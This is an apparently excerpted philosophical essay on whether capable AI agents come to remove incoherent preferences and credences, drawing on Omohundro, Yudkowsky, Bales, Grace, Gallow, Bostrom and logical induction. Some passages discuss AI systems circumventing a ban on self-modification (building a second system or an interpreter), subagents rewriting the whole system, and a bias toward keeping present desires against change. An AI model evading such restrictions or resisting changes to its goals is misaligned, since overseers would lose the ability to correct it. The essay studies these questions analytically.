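For example, moving $1.2 million from options at $600,000 per life to options at $400,000 per life saves three people instead of two. Once no such move is available, Robert's decisions fit a single price per life, though he needn't have that number in mind. If he takes every option under $500,000 per life, rejects every option over $600,000, and has none in between, an observer could describe his decisions with any price in that range.

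Yudkowsky notes that large, indivisible options complicate this. Robert can't afford a programme that would save 100,000 people for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life. Or he might have $4 million left, too little for an option that saves 15 people for $5 million, and spend it on one that saves eight. He has then paid $500,000 per life and passed up an option that cost about $333,000 per life, without wasting anything. So the single price is reliable only for options that are small compared with the budget.

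Robert also doesn't have to value everyone equally. Suppose he moves money so that two more children survive and eight fewer old people do. Elsewhere, he makes two moves that each save one fewer child and two more old people. Altogether, he saves the same number of children as before and four fewer old people. If he cares about old people at all, he has lost four lives for nothing, however he weighs a child's life against an old person's.

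These are dominated strategies and not Dutch books, since nobody offers Robert a bet. But they matter for whether immunity is widely useful, because almost every agent has to divide up limited time, money or computing power, while many might never meet a clever bookie. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the inside of a machine. If a bit more memory would help a chess robot win more games than the same resources spent on processing, the robot should shift resources towards memory until additional resources would be equally useful in either place.

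So agents have reason to remove incoherences that affect how they spend their resources, even in a world with no exploiters. According to Bales, though, such losses justify immunity only to the patterns likely to arise naturally. They give Robert good reason to make his spending on dialysis and hygiene coherent, but not his preferences between lotteries that no hospital will ever run.

### Finding flaws before anyone exploits them

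Omohundro's case for going further depends on self-modification. He expects the process to lead almost every sufficiently powerful system towards the same design, whether it starts as a neural network or a theorem prover. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. The system has goals and can predict how changing its own software or hardware would affect them.
2. An improvement to the system helps with everything it does afterwards.
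3. An incoherence is a way for the system to lose resources by its own values.
4. By examining its own structure, the system can find such weaknesses before anyone exploits them.
5. Removing them is not too expensive.

The conclusion is that the system will remove all its vulnerabilities and, in the limit, behave like the rational agent of economics. The argument applies even without exploiters, because it assumes that the system looks for vulnerabilities in itself.

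The argument depends heavily on the last premise, which is Omohundro's own condition. If a repair takes $1,000 worth of computing and the flaw costs the system $2 a day, the repair pays for itself in 500 days. If the flaw costs $2 a century, that takes 50,000 years. The system also has to find a flaw before it can tell whether fixing it is worthwhile, so the search needs to be cheap too.

Omohundro includes this condition in the conclusion of his later statement of the argument. He expects a sufficiently powerful system to closely approximate the best behaviour possible "for its level of resources", and to become more rational as it gets more of them. He calls rational systems an "attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves, meaning that self-improvement moves other systems towards rationality. This is a prediction about the direction of change, and a system can keep moving that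 way without ever becoming immune to every possible Dutch book.

Omohundro's own account includes another risk. A modification that accidentally changes the system's goals, even slightly, could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. A system this cautious might reasonably leave a small incoherence alone if repairing it meant editing the part of itself that stores its goals.

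Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to forbid a powerful system from modifying itself, because it would look for ways around the ban. Even if it could not access its own code, or were averse to changing it, it might build a second system to do the forbidden computations, or run an interpreter on top of its existing software and modify that instead.

If the argument works, it supports the claim that capable agents seek immunity by default. It also supports the claim that they become immune to all possible books, but only if neither the search nor the repairs ever require too many resources. Bales is unsure whether to expect this kind of self-modification, and bases his version of the argument on something that already happens.

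### Pressure from the people who build the system

AI systems are under heavy optimisation pressure to become capable, which Bales divides into three parts. First, people develop better methods, such as new ways to assign rewards in training, and work on training particular systems. Second, selection keeps the most capable systems in use and drops the others, sometimes through an algorithm designed to imitate evolution, but also because money and attention go to whatever works. Third, AI systems contribute by generating training data or discovering more effective training methods. If exploitability makes a system less competent, this pressure should make systems less exploitable.

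Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that agents can be pushed away from exploitable behavior even if nobody involved has heard of a Dutch book. Programmers who see their system spend $150 on taxis to get back where it started will want to stop it because it wasted $150. A training process that rewards the system for having money left at the end will also discourage the trip. It would be enough for someone or something to register particular losses as losses and change the system in response, as long as the change doesn't require too much computation.

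Developers may also want to change an AI that has no reason to change itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an AI that thinks red balls are worth more on Tuesdays. This preference is coherent, since a red ball on Tuesday and a red ball on Wednesday can be different things to want. But if the AI's owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it's Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have, which gives the owner a reason to change the AI.

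Bales accepts that a lot of optimisation pressure would plausibly make systems less exploitable than a little would, but he doubts that it would produce full immunity, because immunity has drawbacks as well as benefits. The argument from optimisation pressure supports the claim that agents tend to lose incoherences that harm them or their developers. It doesn't show that agents seek immunity by default, because in this argument the developers seek it.

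### Coherent as far as people can tell

Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to people. He doesn't claim that advanced agents will be perfectly coherent, which would take too much computation for any real agent.

His example concerns a mathematical theorem, A, and another result, B, that is very useful for proving it. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely A is to be true, and it answers 60%. They then ask how likely A and B are to both be true. The mention of B gives the agent an idea for proving A, and it answers 80%. Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The agent gave the higher answer without any new evidence about the world, because it had a useful idea that it could have had earlier.

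A bookie who knew that B was useful could profit from this. The bookie buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent for 60 cents, then mentions B and sells the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 80 cents. The bookie is sure to make at least 20 cents, since "A and B" can't pay out unless A does too.

To set this up, the bookie has to see the connection between A and B before the agent does. Yudkowsky's argument is that people won't be able to do this with a sufficiently advanced agent:

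1. Incoherence corresponds to behaviour that visibly wastes something.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes wasteful behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. If people can predict a particular incoherence in advance, it must be cheap to compute, so the agent or its makers could have removed it.
4. So people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in the agent's behaviour, and should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

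In chess, for comparison, a club player can't predict where a grandmaster will go wrong, because a player who could spot the mistake would be at least as good as the grandmaster in that position. The club player does best to assume that each of the grandmaster's moves is sound. But grandmasters do make mistakes, and a strong chess program can exploit them.

If Yudkowsky is right, people will rarely manage to make Dutch books against advanced AI systems, but a more capable AI might still make them against a less capable one. His argument therefore supports only a limited claim, that capable agents become immune to the Dutch books people could think up. That may be enough to predict an AI system's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the system is safe among other AI systems.

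The final step is also open to question, because an agent may still be incoherent even if we can't say where. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the step is an assumption, though he hasn't found a relevant case where it fails.

He lists other gaps too. Some incoherences might be easy to predict but do no damage, so nobody would bother to remove them. There could be an undiscovered way of making decisions that is better than probability and expected utility. Developers might also build a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous computing power, and then prevent it from improving itself. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. He advises against any plan for safe AI that would fail catastrophically if the agent turned out not to be coherent.

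### Ways the prediction could fail

The AI safety writer Wei Dai has suggested three ways sufficiently optimised agents might fail to appear coherent. Bales cites him on the problem of unfamiliar situations. Developers can't train a system on every situation it might meet. In situations like those in training, the system should act much like a rational agent, because training would have favoured any alternative that scored higher. Training provides no similar safeguard in unfamiliar situations. A purchasing system trained on fixed prices might behave sensibly for years and then make cyclical choices at its first auction.

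Dai's own reply is that training on a wide enough range of situations could teach a system to maximise expected utility explicitly, and it might then do so in any situation. That's possible, but the system would have to learn a general method instead of a collection of habits. If it learns only habits, people who know what the training left out may be able to predict where it will fail. So unfamiliar situations are a problem for the claim that advanced agents will appear coherent, but less of one for the claim that agents lose incoherences that harm them, since the developers can retrain the system after it does badly in a few auctions.

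The second possibility is that avoiding an incoherence takes too much computation. Eric Drexler, another researcher, has suggested making AI systems safer by training them to use little computing power. A system trained this way may keep an incoherence because working out how to avoid it would use more computing power than leaving it in place. This doesn't directly contradict Yudkowsky, who expects optimisation to remove incoherence only when that takes a reasonable amount of resources. It would contradict him if the system used so little computing power that people could foresee losses it was unable to check for. As Dai notes, computing keeps getting cheaper, so developers would have to keep treating it as more expensive than it was. Any developer who stopped doing so could build a more competitive system.

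Developers might also want an incoherent agent. Peter Eckersley proposed that an AI system could handle moral uncertainty by containing several subagents, each representing a different moral theory, and picking one at random to make each decision. Suppose one subagent would clear a forest to build a road and another would remove the road to restore the forest. If they take turns, the system could pay for both projects and end up with the forest it started with. People can easily predict this kind of waste, so the system would be a counterexample for as long as it lasted.

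The system might not stay incoherent. Dai notes that one subagent could use its turn to rewrite the whole system in its own favour, or several could agree to merge into a more coherent agent. Competition might also force the developers to abandon the design. The system's continued incoherence therefore depends on whether anyone can stop it from modifying itself. Omohundro thinks this is hopeless, while Yudkowsky thinks it is difficult but might be possible.

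### A force towards coherence

Grace argues more modestly that coherence arguments describe a force acting on agents, not the state they will end up in. The force can work through the agent's own incentives, its makers' incentives, or coherent agents' advantage over incoherent competitors. It makes some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out.

This is partly a reply to Shah's argument about the twitching robot. Grace objects that the force depends on what happens inside the agent, not on whether an observer can make its behaviour look consistent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars behave the same way, but we should expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

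Her example of a machine with such a conflict is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose only extra feature is classes they can't attend. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. An observer could also interpret its choices as showing that it just likes agreeing to things.

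Grace also expects the force to push agents in a fairly predictable direction. Suppose an agent is indifferent between buying and not buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It's much less likely to start valuing some exact sequence of purchases that justifies everything it has done. Becoming coherent would therefore make it waste less and pursue roughly its old goals more effectively.

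Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. AI Impacts, the research group that published her post, summarises the conditions under which an agent would change without outside help. The agent has to be able to detect its incoherence and alter its own preferences, and it has to face a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority. It also has to respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent. It may not, because an agent with cyclic preferences might conclude that losing the money was good, since it preferred the result of each trade that led to the loss. Grace concedes it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that such agents often do in practice.

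Shah replied that he mostly agreed. He thought the argument for more coherence works if an agent cares about something reasonably simple. His objection was to the earlier inference that an intelligent agent will care about anything at all. He questioned, for instance, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about things. Grace then suggested that the force moves agents from having goals weakly towards having them strongly. Shah accepted this, along with her view that nobody knows how strong the force is in between.

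Ngo's objection was more basic, because he doubted that anyone knows what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a theorem, to be a coherent utility maximiser. Grace wants to define preferences by what is inside the agent, but she ends up identifying them by the behaviour they tend to produce. Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. We might be able to prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't get far. Another participant replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to prioritise patients would still be a major advance. Ngo agreed that it would help with prioritising, but he worried about people using utility as the engineer uses health points, to reason about how a mind works inside.

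Grace can explain why the gym assistant's makers would want to fix it without relying on a full theory of preferences, because they can see the user losing an extra dollar each week. But another commenter on her post pointed out that an agent might block a particular money pump with an easy workaround, which would weaken the pressure to become coherent. For example, the assistant's makers could add a rule against accepting any discount that cancels a feature it has just paid for. The user would stop losing money at the gym, but the assistant would still weigh money inconsistently everywhere else.

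## Why might a capable agent leave its incoherence alone?

Bostrom counts cognitive enhancement among the convergent goals because an agent that reasons better is more likely to get what it wants. But in the same part of *The Superintelligent Will*, he warns that some kinds of rationality may not help an agent, and his example is immunity to Dutch books. He accepts that a clever bookie could take money from an agent with incoherent credences, but denies that this gives agents "any strong general instrumental reasons to seek to iron out all probabilistic incoherency".

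An agent has little to lose from incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a bookie who would exploit them, or if it has a policy of never betting. It may even benefit from them, since it saves the effort of checking them against each other, and they may help it get on with others. For example, a football fan might give their team a 90% chance of winning each match this season, but only a 10% chance of winning more than half of them. These beliefs are incoherent, but the fan's confidence before each match probably helps them get on with other fans.

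Bostrom takes a similar view of knowledge and intelligence in general. In standard models, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to that agent. Intelligence can also require more resources than its benefits justify. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

His doubt about Dutch books concerns the range of situations in which immunity is useful, not the range of final goals.

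Refusing to bet is only a partial defence against Dutch books, because many ordinary decisions work like bets. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction to the subject, points out that the usual argument assumes people want to win bets, when some might prefer life without the money. But someone who avoids bets for that reason can still lose money through incoherent credences. Suppose a person organising a village fair has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. For $550 they can hire a marquee that will prevent $1,000 of damage if it rains. For another $550 they can buy ice cream that will sell for $1,000 if it stays dry and for nothing if it doesn't. Each purchase looks worth $600 to them, so they make both. They spend $1,100 and get $1,000 of benefit whatever the weather.

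So Bostrom's doubt is most convincing for credences that don't guide any decision the agent is likely to face. He says only that agents lack a strong general reason to remove *all* incoherence, so the organiser still has a good reason to make their beliefs about the weather coherent.

### What immunity is worth

Bales applies similar reasoning to preferences. A weakness causes no loss if nobody exploits it. Suppose an AI system has cyclic preferences between three rare minerals. To run a money pump on it, someone has to know about the cycle, want to profit from it, and have access to the minerals. If one trader in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one trader in a thousand would meet all three.

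Even a determined exploiter may not need a money pump. Employers can exploit workers through economic power, and states can make demands on each other by threatening to invade. Neither method requires the victim to have incoherent preferences. If a criminal could take $1,000 from an AI system through a series of mineral trades that leads back to where it started, or $900 by sending it a fake invoice, making the system's preferences coherent might save only $100.

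Bales leaves room for immunity to have some value, since some exploiters will have no method other than the money pump. But to estimate that value, we have to subtract what other exploiters would have taken by other means.

### What immunity costs

Making an agent's preferences coherent takes time and computing power that its developers could spend on something else. If a trading system loses more money to people who know more about the stock market than to people who exploit cycles in its preferences, its developers would do better to teach it about the stock market.

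Coherence also takes computation. An agent can reduce this computation by describing the world more coarsely, but it may then miss differences that matter. For example, a delivery system that treats every weekday as the same has fewer preferences to keep consistent, but it won't account for heavier traffic on Fridays.

The third drawback Bales identifies arises when an AI system helps to build its successor. For example, a system that manages a company's inventory might prefer a warehouse in Memphis to one in New York, one in New York to one in Chicago, and one in Chicago to one in Memphis. It could give its successor a consistent ranking, with Memphis first, New York second and Chicago third. If the inventory is in Chicago, the successor will pay $100 to move it to Memphis. But that move makes things worse by the standards of the older system, which prefers Chicago to Memphis.

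A different ranking wouldn't solve the problem. To avoid every payment of this kind, the successor must never prefer one city to another when the older system has the opposite preference. It must then like Memphis at least as much as New York, New York at least as much as Chicago, and Chicago at least as much as Memphis. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must be indifferent between all three cities. It would then never pay to move between them, even when the older system wants the move.

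This assumes that the older system cares where the stock is, no matter who moves it. It also doesn't show that the older system should copy its own preferences. A successor with the same cycle could pay $100 for each stage of a round trip and end up $300 poorer with the stock back where it started. The older system would have to estimate which kind of waste was more likely, and if nobody is offering round trips, it might reasonably keep the cycle.

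Developers may also make a system incoherent deliberately. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes training AI systems never to do certain things, such as killing people, however much good would come of it. Almost any act carries some risk of death, so these systems would ignore the risk when it was small enough, which would violate independence.

In Barrington's example, Ronnie is under a duty of this kind and is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is next, firing will only frighten her. A 1% risk of killing her is small enough to ignore, so Ronnie should fire to protect the others. If he knew that the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid firing. If he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her. So he fires when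 he doesn't know whether the loaded chamber is next, even though he would hold back if he found out either way.

Barrington argues that training needn't remove this pattern, because developers can penalise risk directly. For instance, they might penalise a medical system for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. A system that switched to maximising expected value would then receive less reward. Someone could still charge Ronnie a dollar for not telling him which chamber is loaded, since he would rather fire in ignorance than find out and hold back. But if training rewards him for respecting his duty, he has no reason to stop respecting it.

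### When is a repair worth making?

A simple rule combines most of these considerations. An agent should remove an incoherence if

n × L + w > C

Here n is the number of times the agent expects to meet someone who exploits the incoherence, and L is how much it loses each time before it notices. The agent also expects to lose w without any adversary, as with the organiser's $100. C is the cost of finding and removing the incoherence, including any side effects the agent dislikes. All four depend on the agent's values, though dollars are good enough for an example.

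Let L be $1,000, C be $500 and w be zero. If the agent expects a 1% chance of one encounter, the incoherence will cost it $10 on average, so it should leave the incoherence alone. If it expects five encounters, the incoherence will cost it $5,000, and it should pay for the repair. The two costs are equal when the expected number of encounters is 0.5.

Losses that involve no adversary can be enough to justify fixing incoherence. An organiser who expects to run ten fairs will lose $1,000 by buying both the marquee and the ice cream each time. Paying $500 to fix their credences would be worthwhile even if they never met a bookie.

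The rule compares repairing the incoherence with doing nothing, but an agent can also protect itself without changing its preferences. Bales suggests that AI systems might act like expected utility maximisers only in the situations they meet most often, or only where they are most at risk. The warehouse system, for example, could keep a log and refuse to trade with anyone who has already taken it round the three cities. Suppose this patch costs $20 to write, and one trip round the cities costs $30 in fees.

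| Response | Initial cost | Loss per encounter | Total, 0.01 encounters | Total, 5 encounters | Total, 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1,000 | $10 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Stop after one loop | $20 | $30 | $20.30 | $170 | $3,020 |
| Repair the preferences | $500 | $0 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

With five encounters, the repair is much better than doing nothing, but the patch is better still. The repair becomes the cheapest option only above 16 encounters. Below that, a sensible agent would respond to its losses but remain exploitable in the strict sense, because anyone who offered it the three moves would still be certain to make $30.

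A second kind of patch is to refuse suspicious offers, such as any trade proposed by a stranger. This would protect the system from most money pumps without requiring it to understand them, but it would also lose the income from strangers' honest offers. The patch is worse than the repair if those offers would have brought in $2,000, but better if they would have brought in $50. In the $50 case, it's also better than the log when the system expects five encounters.

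Patches like these work best against exploiters who behave predictably. Someone who knows about the log could send a different trader for each loop, or look for another cycle in the system's preferences. If they found 200 cycles, each worth $30, they could take $6,000 without completing any loop twice. Repairing only the preferences about warehouses wouldn't stop them, so the system would need to repair everything or add a more general patch.

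### Exploiters who go looking

Omohundro's argument about competition suggests that n shouldn't be treated as fixed, as it has been so far, because rivals have a reason to search for flaws and concentrate on the ones they find. If an exploiter can make $1,000 from a flaw, it's worth spending several hundred dollars to find it. A flaw that would rarely matter if the agent met exploiters by chance could then matter often, especially if adversaries can inspect the agent's code.

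AI systems are also easy to copy. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the warehouse system, each with a 1% chance of meeting an exploiter. The company should expect 100 encounters, as in the last column of the table. It can work out the repair once and install it in every copy. If installation costs almost nothing, $500 of work prevents an expected $100,000 of losses, though the same repair would not be worth making for a single copy.

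Having many copies also helps the defenders, because the company could notice the first few losses and install the $20 patch on every copy before the rest of the exploiters arrived. But an adversary could still study the flaw privately and attack all the copies on the same day.

One could also reply to Bales that repairs should get easier as systems become more capable. He accepts that with enough optimisation pressure, developers might no longer have to choose between making a system coherent and improving it in other ways, but he doubts there will ever be that much. A more capable agent may also have more to repair, because it notices more differences between options. An agent that distinguishes ten options has 45 pairs to compare consistently, while one that distinguishes 1,000 has 499,500.

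In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to a broader version of this reply, which claims that a superintelligent agent could acquire almost anything useful with little sacrifice. What counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can say the sacrifice will be small without assuming something about the agent's desires. A system that can check its preferences in a second still sacrifices a lot if it badly wanted to spend that second calculating pi. The objection is fair for superintelligence in general, but it's less of a problem for predictions about a company's trading system, because we know something about what the company wants and can see what it pays for computing.

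Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly because it has nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which could let it shape the future as it likes. If it succeeded, though, it might have no rivals left to act as bookies. Its remaining reason to become coherent would be w, its losses without an adversary. These could be enormous, since wasting 0.1% of a $1 trillion budget costs $1 billion, compared with $1,000 for a $1 million budget.

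### People as a counterexample

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed Omohundro's argument as part of a study of well-known predictions about AI. They thought he had made a good case for a weak claim, that an AI system could develop the drives he describes. They tested a stronger claim, that it very probably would, by considering people. If an AI system could have any motivation that a person can, and almost all intelligent agents develop these drives, people should have them too.

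People seem to leave their incoherence alone. They aren't expected utility maximisers, except perhaps for financial traders during working hours, and they don't often try to become more rational. Some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who thought learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Others give up some mental ability for pleasure, or leave high-powered careers.

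A critic replied that most of this is no evidence against Omohundro. Omohundro treats rationality as a means to an agent's final goals, so we should expect an agent to give some of it up when doing so serves those goals better. Similarly, people who spend their money on holidays can still value money as a means to what they want. Someone who drinks at a party could value clear thinking a great deal but value the party more that evening, so trading cognition for pleasure doesn't show, as another participant thought, that a person doesn't value being more rational.

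The small losses that people put up with are evidence that a capable agent might leave its incoherence alone. Armstrong and his colleagues mention extended warranties and marketing gimmicks. People fall for these, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same obvious trick. An AI system that was equally good at limiting its losses would be under little pressure to become fully rational. An expected utility maximiser would object to every small avoidable loss, but an agent that isn't one yet may not.

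People show that an agent can be intelligent and successful while remaining incoherent, but they are poor evidence about agents that can easily rewrite themselves. The critic also pointed out that people face constraints that almost no AI system would. Someone who wastes $50 a year on warranties can't directly edit the preference responsible, and changing it might take years of practice, whereas a system that could make the same change for $5 would be foolish not to.

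Armstrong and his colleagues also describe a risk for self-modifying agents. An expected utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent with several vaguely defined values might worry about leaving one out when it wrote the function. If it then kept improving itself, the mistake would become more serious and it might never be able to undo it. An agent that doesn't understand its own values well could reasonably decide that becoming coherent is too dangerous.

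They add that groups of agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion. Such an agreement would be easiest to keep where nobody is trying to exploit the members. Agents in a competitive environment have a much stronger reason to become rational.

### Would randomly chosen goals favour coherence?

Bostrom argues that because some things would be useful to many agents, many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow points out that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent might be better off with coherent preferences and still have good reason not to go to the trouble of acquiring them.

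To find out what agents would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and, much as Tarsney does, draws her desires at random without favouring any outcome. Each outcome's value is independent of the others and equally likely to fall a given distance above or below the average. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If she would choose some option more often than chance, Gallow counts this as a modest form of convergence.

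Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. If one option is to spend resources on checking her preferences and the other is to do nothing, there is a 50% chance that she will choose the check.

This even applies to the two rain tickets. Nothing in the random draw makes Sia want money, so half of the possible Sias would rather buy both tickets and end up 20 cents poorer. These Sias wouldn't be exploited, because they get what they want. Gallow's method can't produce a Sia who suffers a loss by her own standards and gets nothing in return, because it assumes that she maximises expected utility. It can therefore show only whether an already coherent agent would tend to take steps to stay coherent, not whether incoherent agents tend to become coherent.

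Gallow does find three biases. One favours options that leave less to chance, provided that the values come from the same bell-shaped distribution and Sia is choosing between at least three options. The value of an option with a certain result is a single random draw. The value of an option with two equally likely results is the average of two draws, which is usually less extreme. Its spread is

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

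times as wide. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow thinks that cognitive enhancement will, if anything, leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she'll choose once she has become cleverer. A small repair to her preferences might be more predictable, but nothing guarantees that it would be.

Another bias favours options that allow more choices later. Suppose that if Sia loses 20 cents, only one outcome is possible, but if she keeps the money, she can save it or buy one of three things. She'll keep it unless the outcome of losing it is better than all four of the others. If the values of the five outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that she keeps the money is 4/5.

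This gives agents with very different goals a common reason to avoid losing resources, but only in situations where they would lose them. If Sia never meets a bookie, protecting herself against bookies gives her no additional choices, and spending money on protection might leave her with fewer. Bostrom's doubt about the range of situations therefore still applies even when the goals are random.

The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she'll get whichever prize she now prefers. She should change them only if getting *a* with changed desires is better than getting either prize with her present desires. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, changing her desires is best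 a third of the time, so she keeps them with probability 2/3.

Sia's desires are coherent, so she stays coherent by keeping them. The calculation doesn't apply to an agent with cyclic preferences, because no utility function fits them. But the bias arises because an agent with new desires may choose things the present agent doesn't want, and the warehouse system has the same reason not to give its successor a consistent ranking. If anything, a general tendency to preserve one's desires would help preserve the system's cyclic preferences.

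## Can any agent be safe from every Dutch book?

Suppose a company decided to remove every incoherence from its AI system, whatever the cost. It would have to find them first, and even four beliefs can be incoherent in a way that is easy to miss. Take an agent with a credence of 0.8 in each of these claims about a party (where "or" allows for both):

- Ann will come or Bob will come.
- Ann will come or Bob will stay away.
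- Ann will stay away or Bob will come.
- Ann will stay away or Bob will stay away.

Any three of these credences are coherent together, but all four are not, because exactly three of the four claims will be true whoever comes. If Ann and Bob both come, for instance, only the last claim is false. So a bookie can charge the agent 80 cents for a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the agent will pay $3.20 and collect $3.00.

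Computer scientists call the task of checking whether a list like this is coherent probabilistic satisfiability. The list is coherent if probability can be divided among the possible combinations of guests so that every claim gets its stated credence. Each of the four combinations here makes a different claim false, so each would need a probability of 0.2. These add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the list is incoherent.

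With n guests there are 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that examined a billion combinations a second would need 13 days for 50 guests and about 40 trillion years for 100. Cleverer methods don't examine every combination, but nobody has found one that is fast on every list, and there's good reason to doubt that one exists. If every credence on the list is 1, the list is coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, and a fast method for that would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

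Immunity to Dutch books is even harder to achieve for mathematical claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general procedure can determine whether a given sentence is a logical truth. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, goes further, concluding from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer program can assign probabilities to all the sentences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic, in a way that is consistent with the theory.

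A bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent by using a single logical fact that the agent doesn't know. For example, an agent that hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi might sensibly have a credence of 0.5 that it's odd. Someone who has calculated the digit can make a certain 50 cents by buying or selling, at 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is odd. If the agent had to post a price, it could avoid this loss only by posting whichever of $0 or $1 happened to be right, even though neither price reflects its evidence.

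### Acting as if

Bales discusses an argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that an agent can't get around these calculations by just acting as if it had done them. Imagine a driver who always takes the shortest possible route through any set of towns. Whether the driver uses a map or instinct, some process has to produce those routes, so if no feasible process can produce them all, there can't be such a driver. In the same way, if maximising expected utility takes an impossible amount of computation, so does always behaving as if one were maximising it.

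Bales replies that an agent could describe the world more coarsely, or use a feasible method that only comes close to maximising expected utility. Expected utility theory would still be a good but imperfect model of an agent that used such a method.

This is a reasonable defence of the model, but an agent that is nearly coherent can still be exploited. If the agent lowers each of its four credences about the party to 0.751, the bookie would make only 0.4 cents from four tickets with $1 prizes, but $4,000 from four tickets with $1 million prizes.

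### A market in mathematical claims

*Embedded Agency* mentions the possible response of counting only the Dutch books that someone could find with a fairly quick calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea into a precise criterion.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it's false. If the price is 98 cents today, the reasoner has a credence of 0.98 in the claim and must buy or sell shares at that price. A slow process proves theorems and adds them to a public list day by day.

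A trader is a strategy for this market that uses the day's number and all the prices so far to produce each day's orders to buy and sell. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. The trader must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time on day n never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³.

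Many claims will never be settled, so a trader's winnings must be measured another way. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every possible world that simple logic alone can't rule out given the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it risks a limited sum for unlimited possible profits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most the $4.50 it spent on the first nine days. From then on, each share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000, and its profit keeps growing without limit.

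Traders can also profit from claims that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares in one claim at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the list later shows that at least one of the claims is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credences become fully coherent in the limit. Its prices must settle down, because if one kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, making 20 cents each time. A similar argument shows that a logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. If nobody can quickly predict the remote digits of pi, the inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

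The algorithm that produces these prices works roughly as follows:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and include more of them each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine their orders into those of one large trader.
4. Find prices at which the large trader makes almost no trades.

Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the price. If the large trader would buy a share at 20 cents and sell it at 80, it would do neither at some price in between. Since it hardly trades at those prices, its total profit stays limited. The budgets also limit the losses of the traders in the pool, so no trader can make an unlimited profit at the others' expense.

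Continuity makes it possible to price even a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, there would be no price at which they stopped trading. A continuous trader must buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, so the market can settle at 50 cents.

### Safe in the long run

The criterion rules out unlimited profits but not large ones. A trader that makes $1 million on one day and nothing afterwards hasn't exploited the market in the criterion's sense. For the same reason, you can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and it will still be a logical inductor. Its credences for the first million days could all be as incoherent as the ones about the party.

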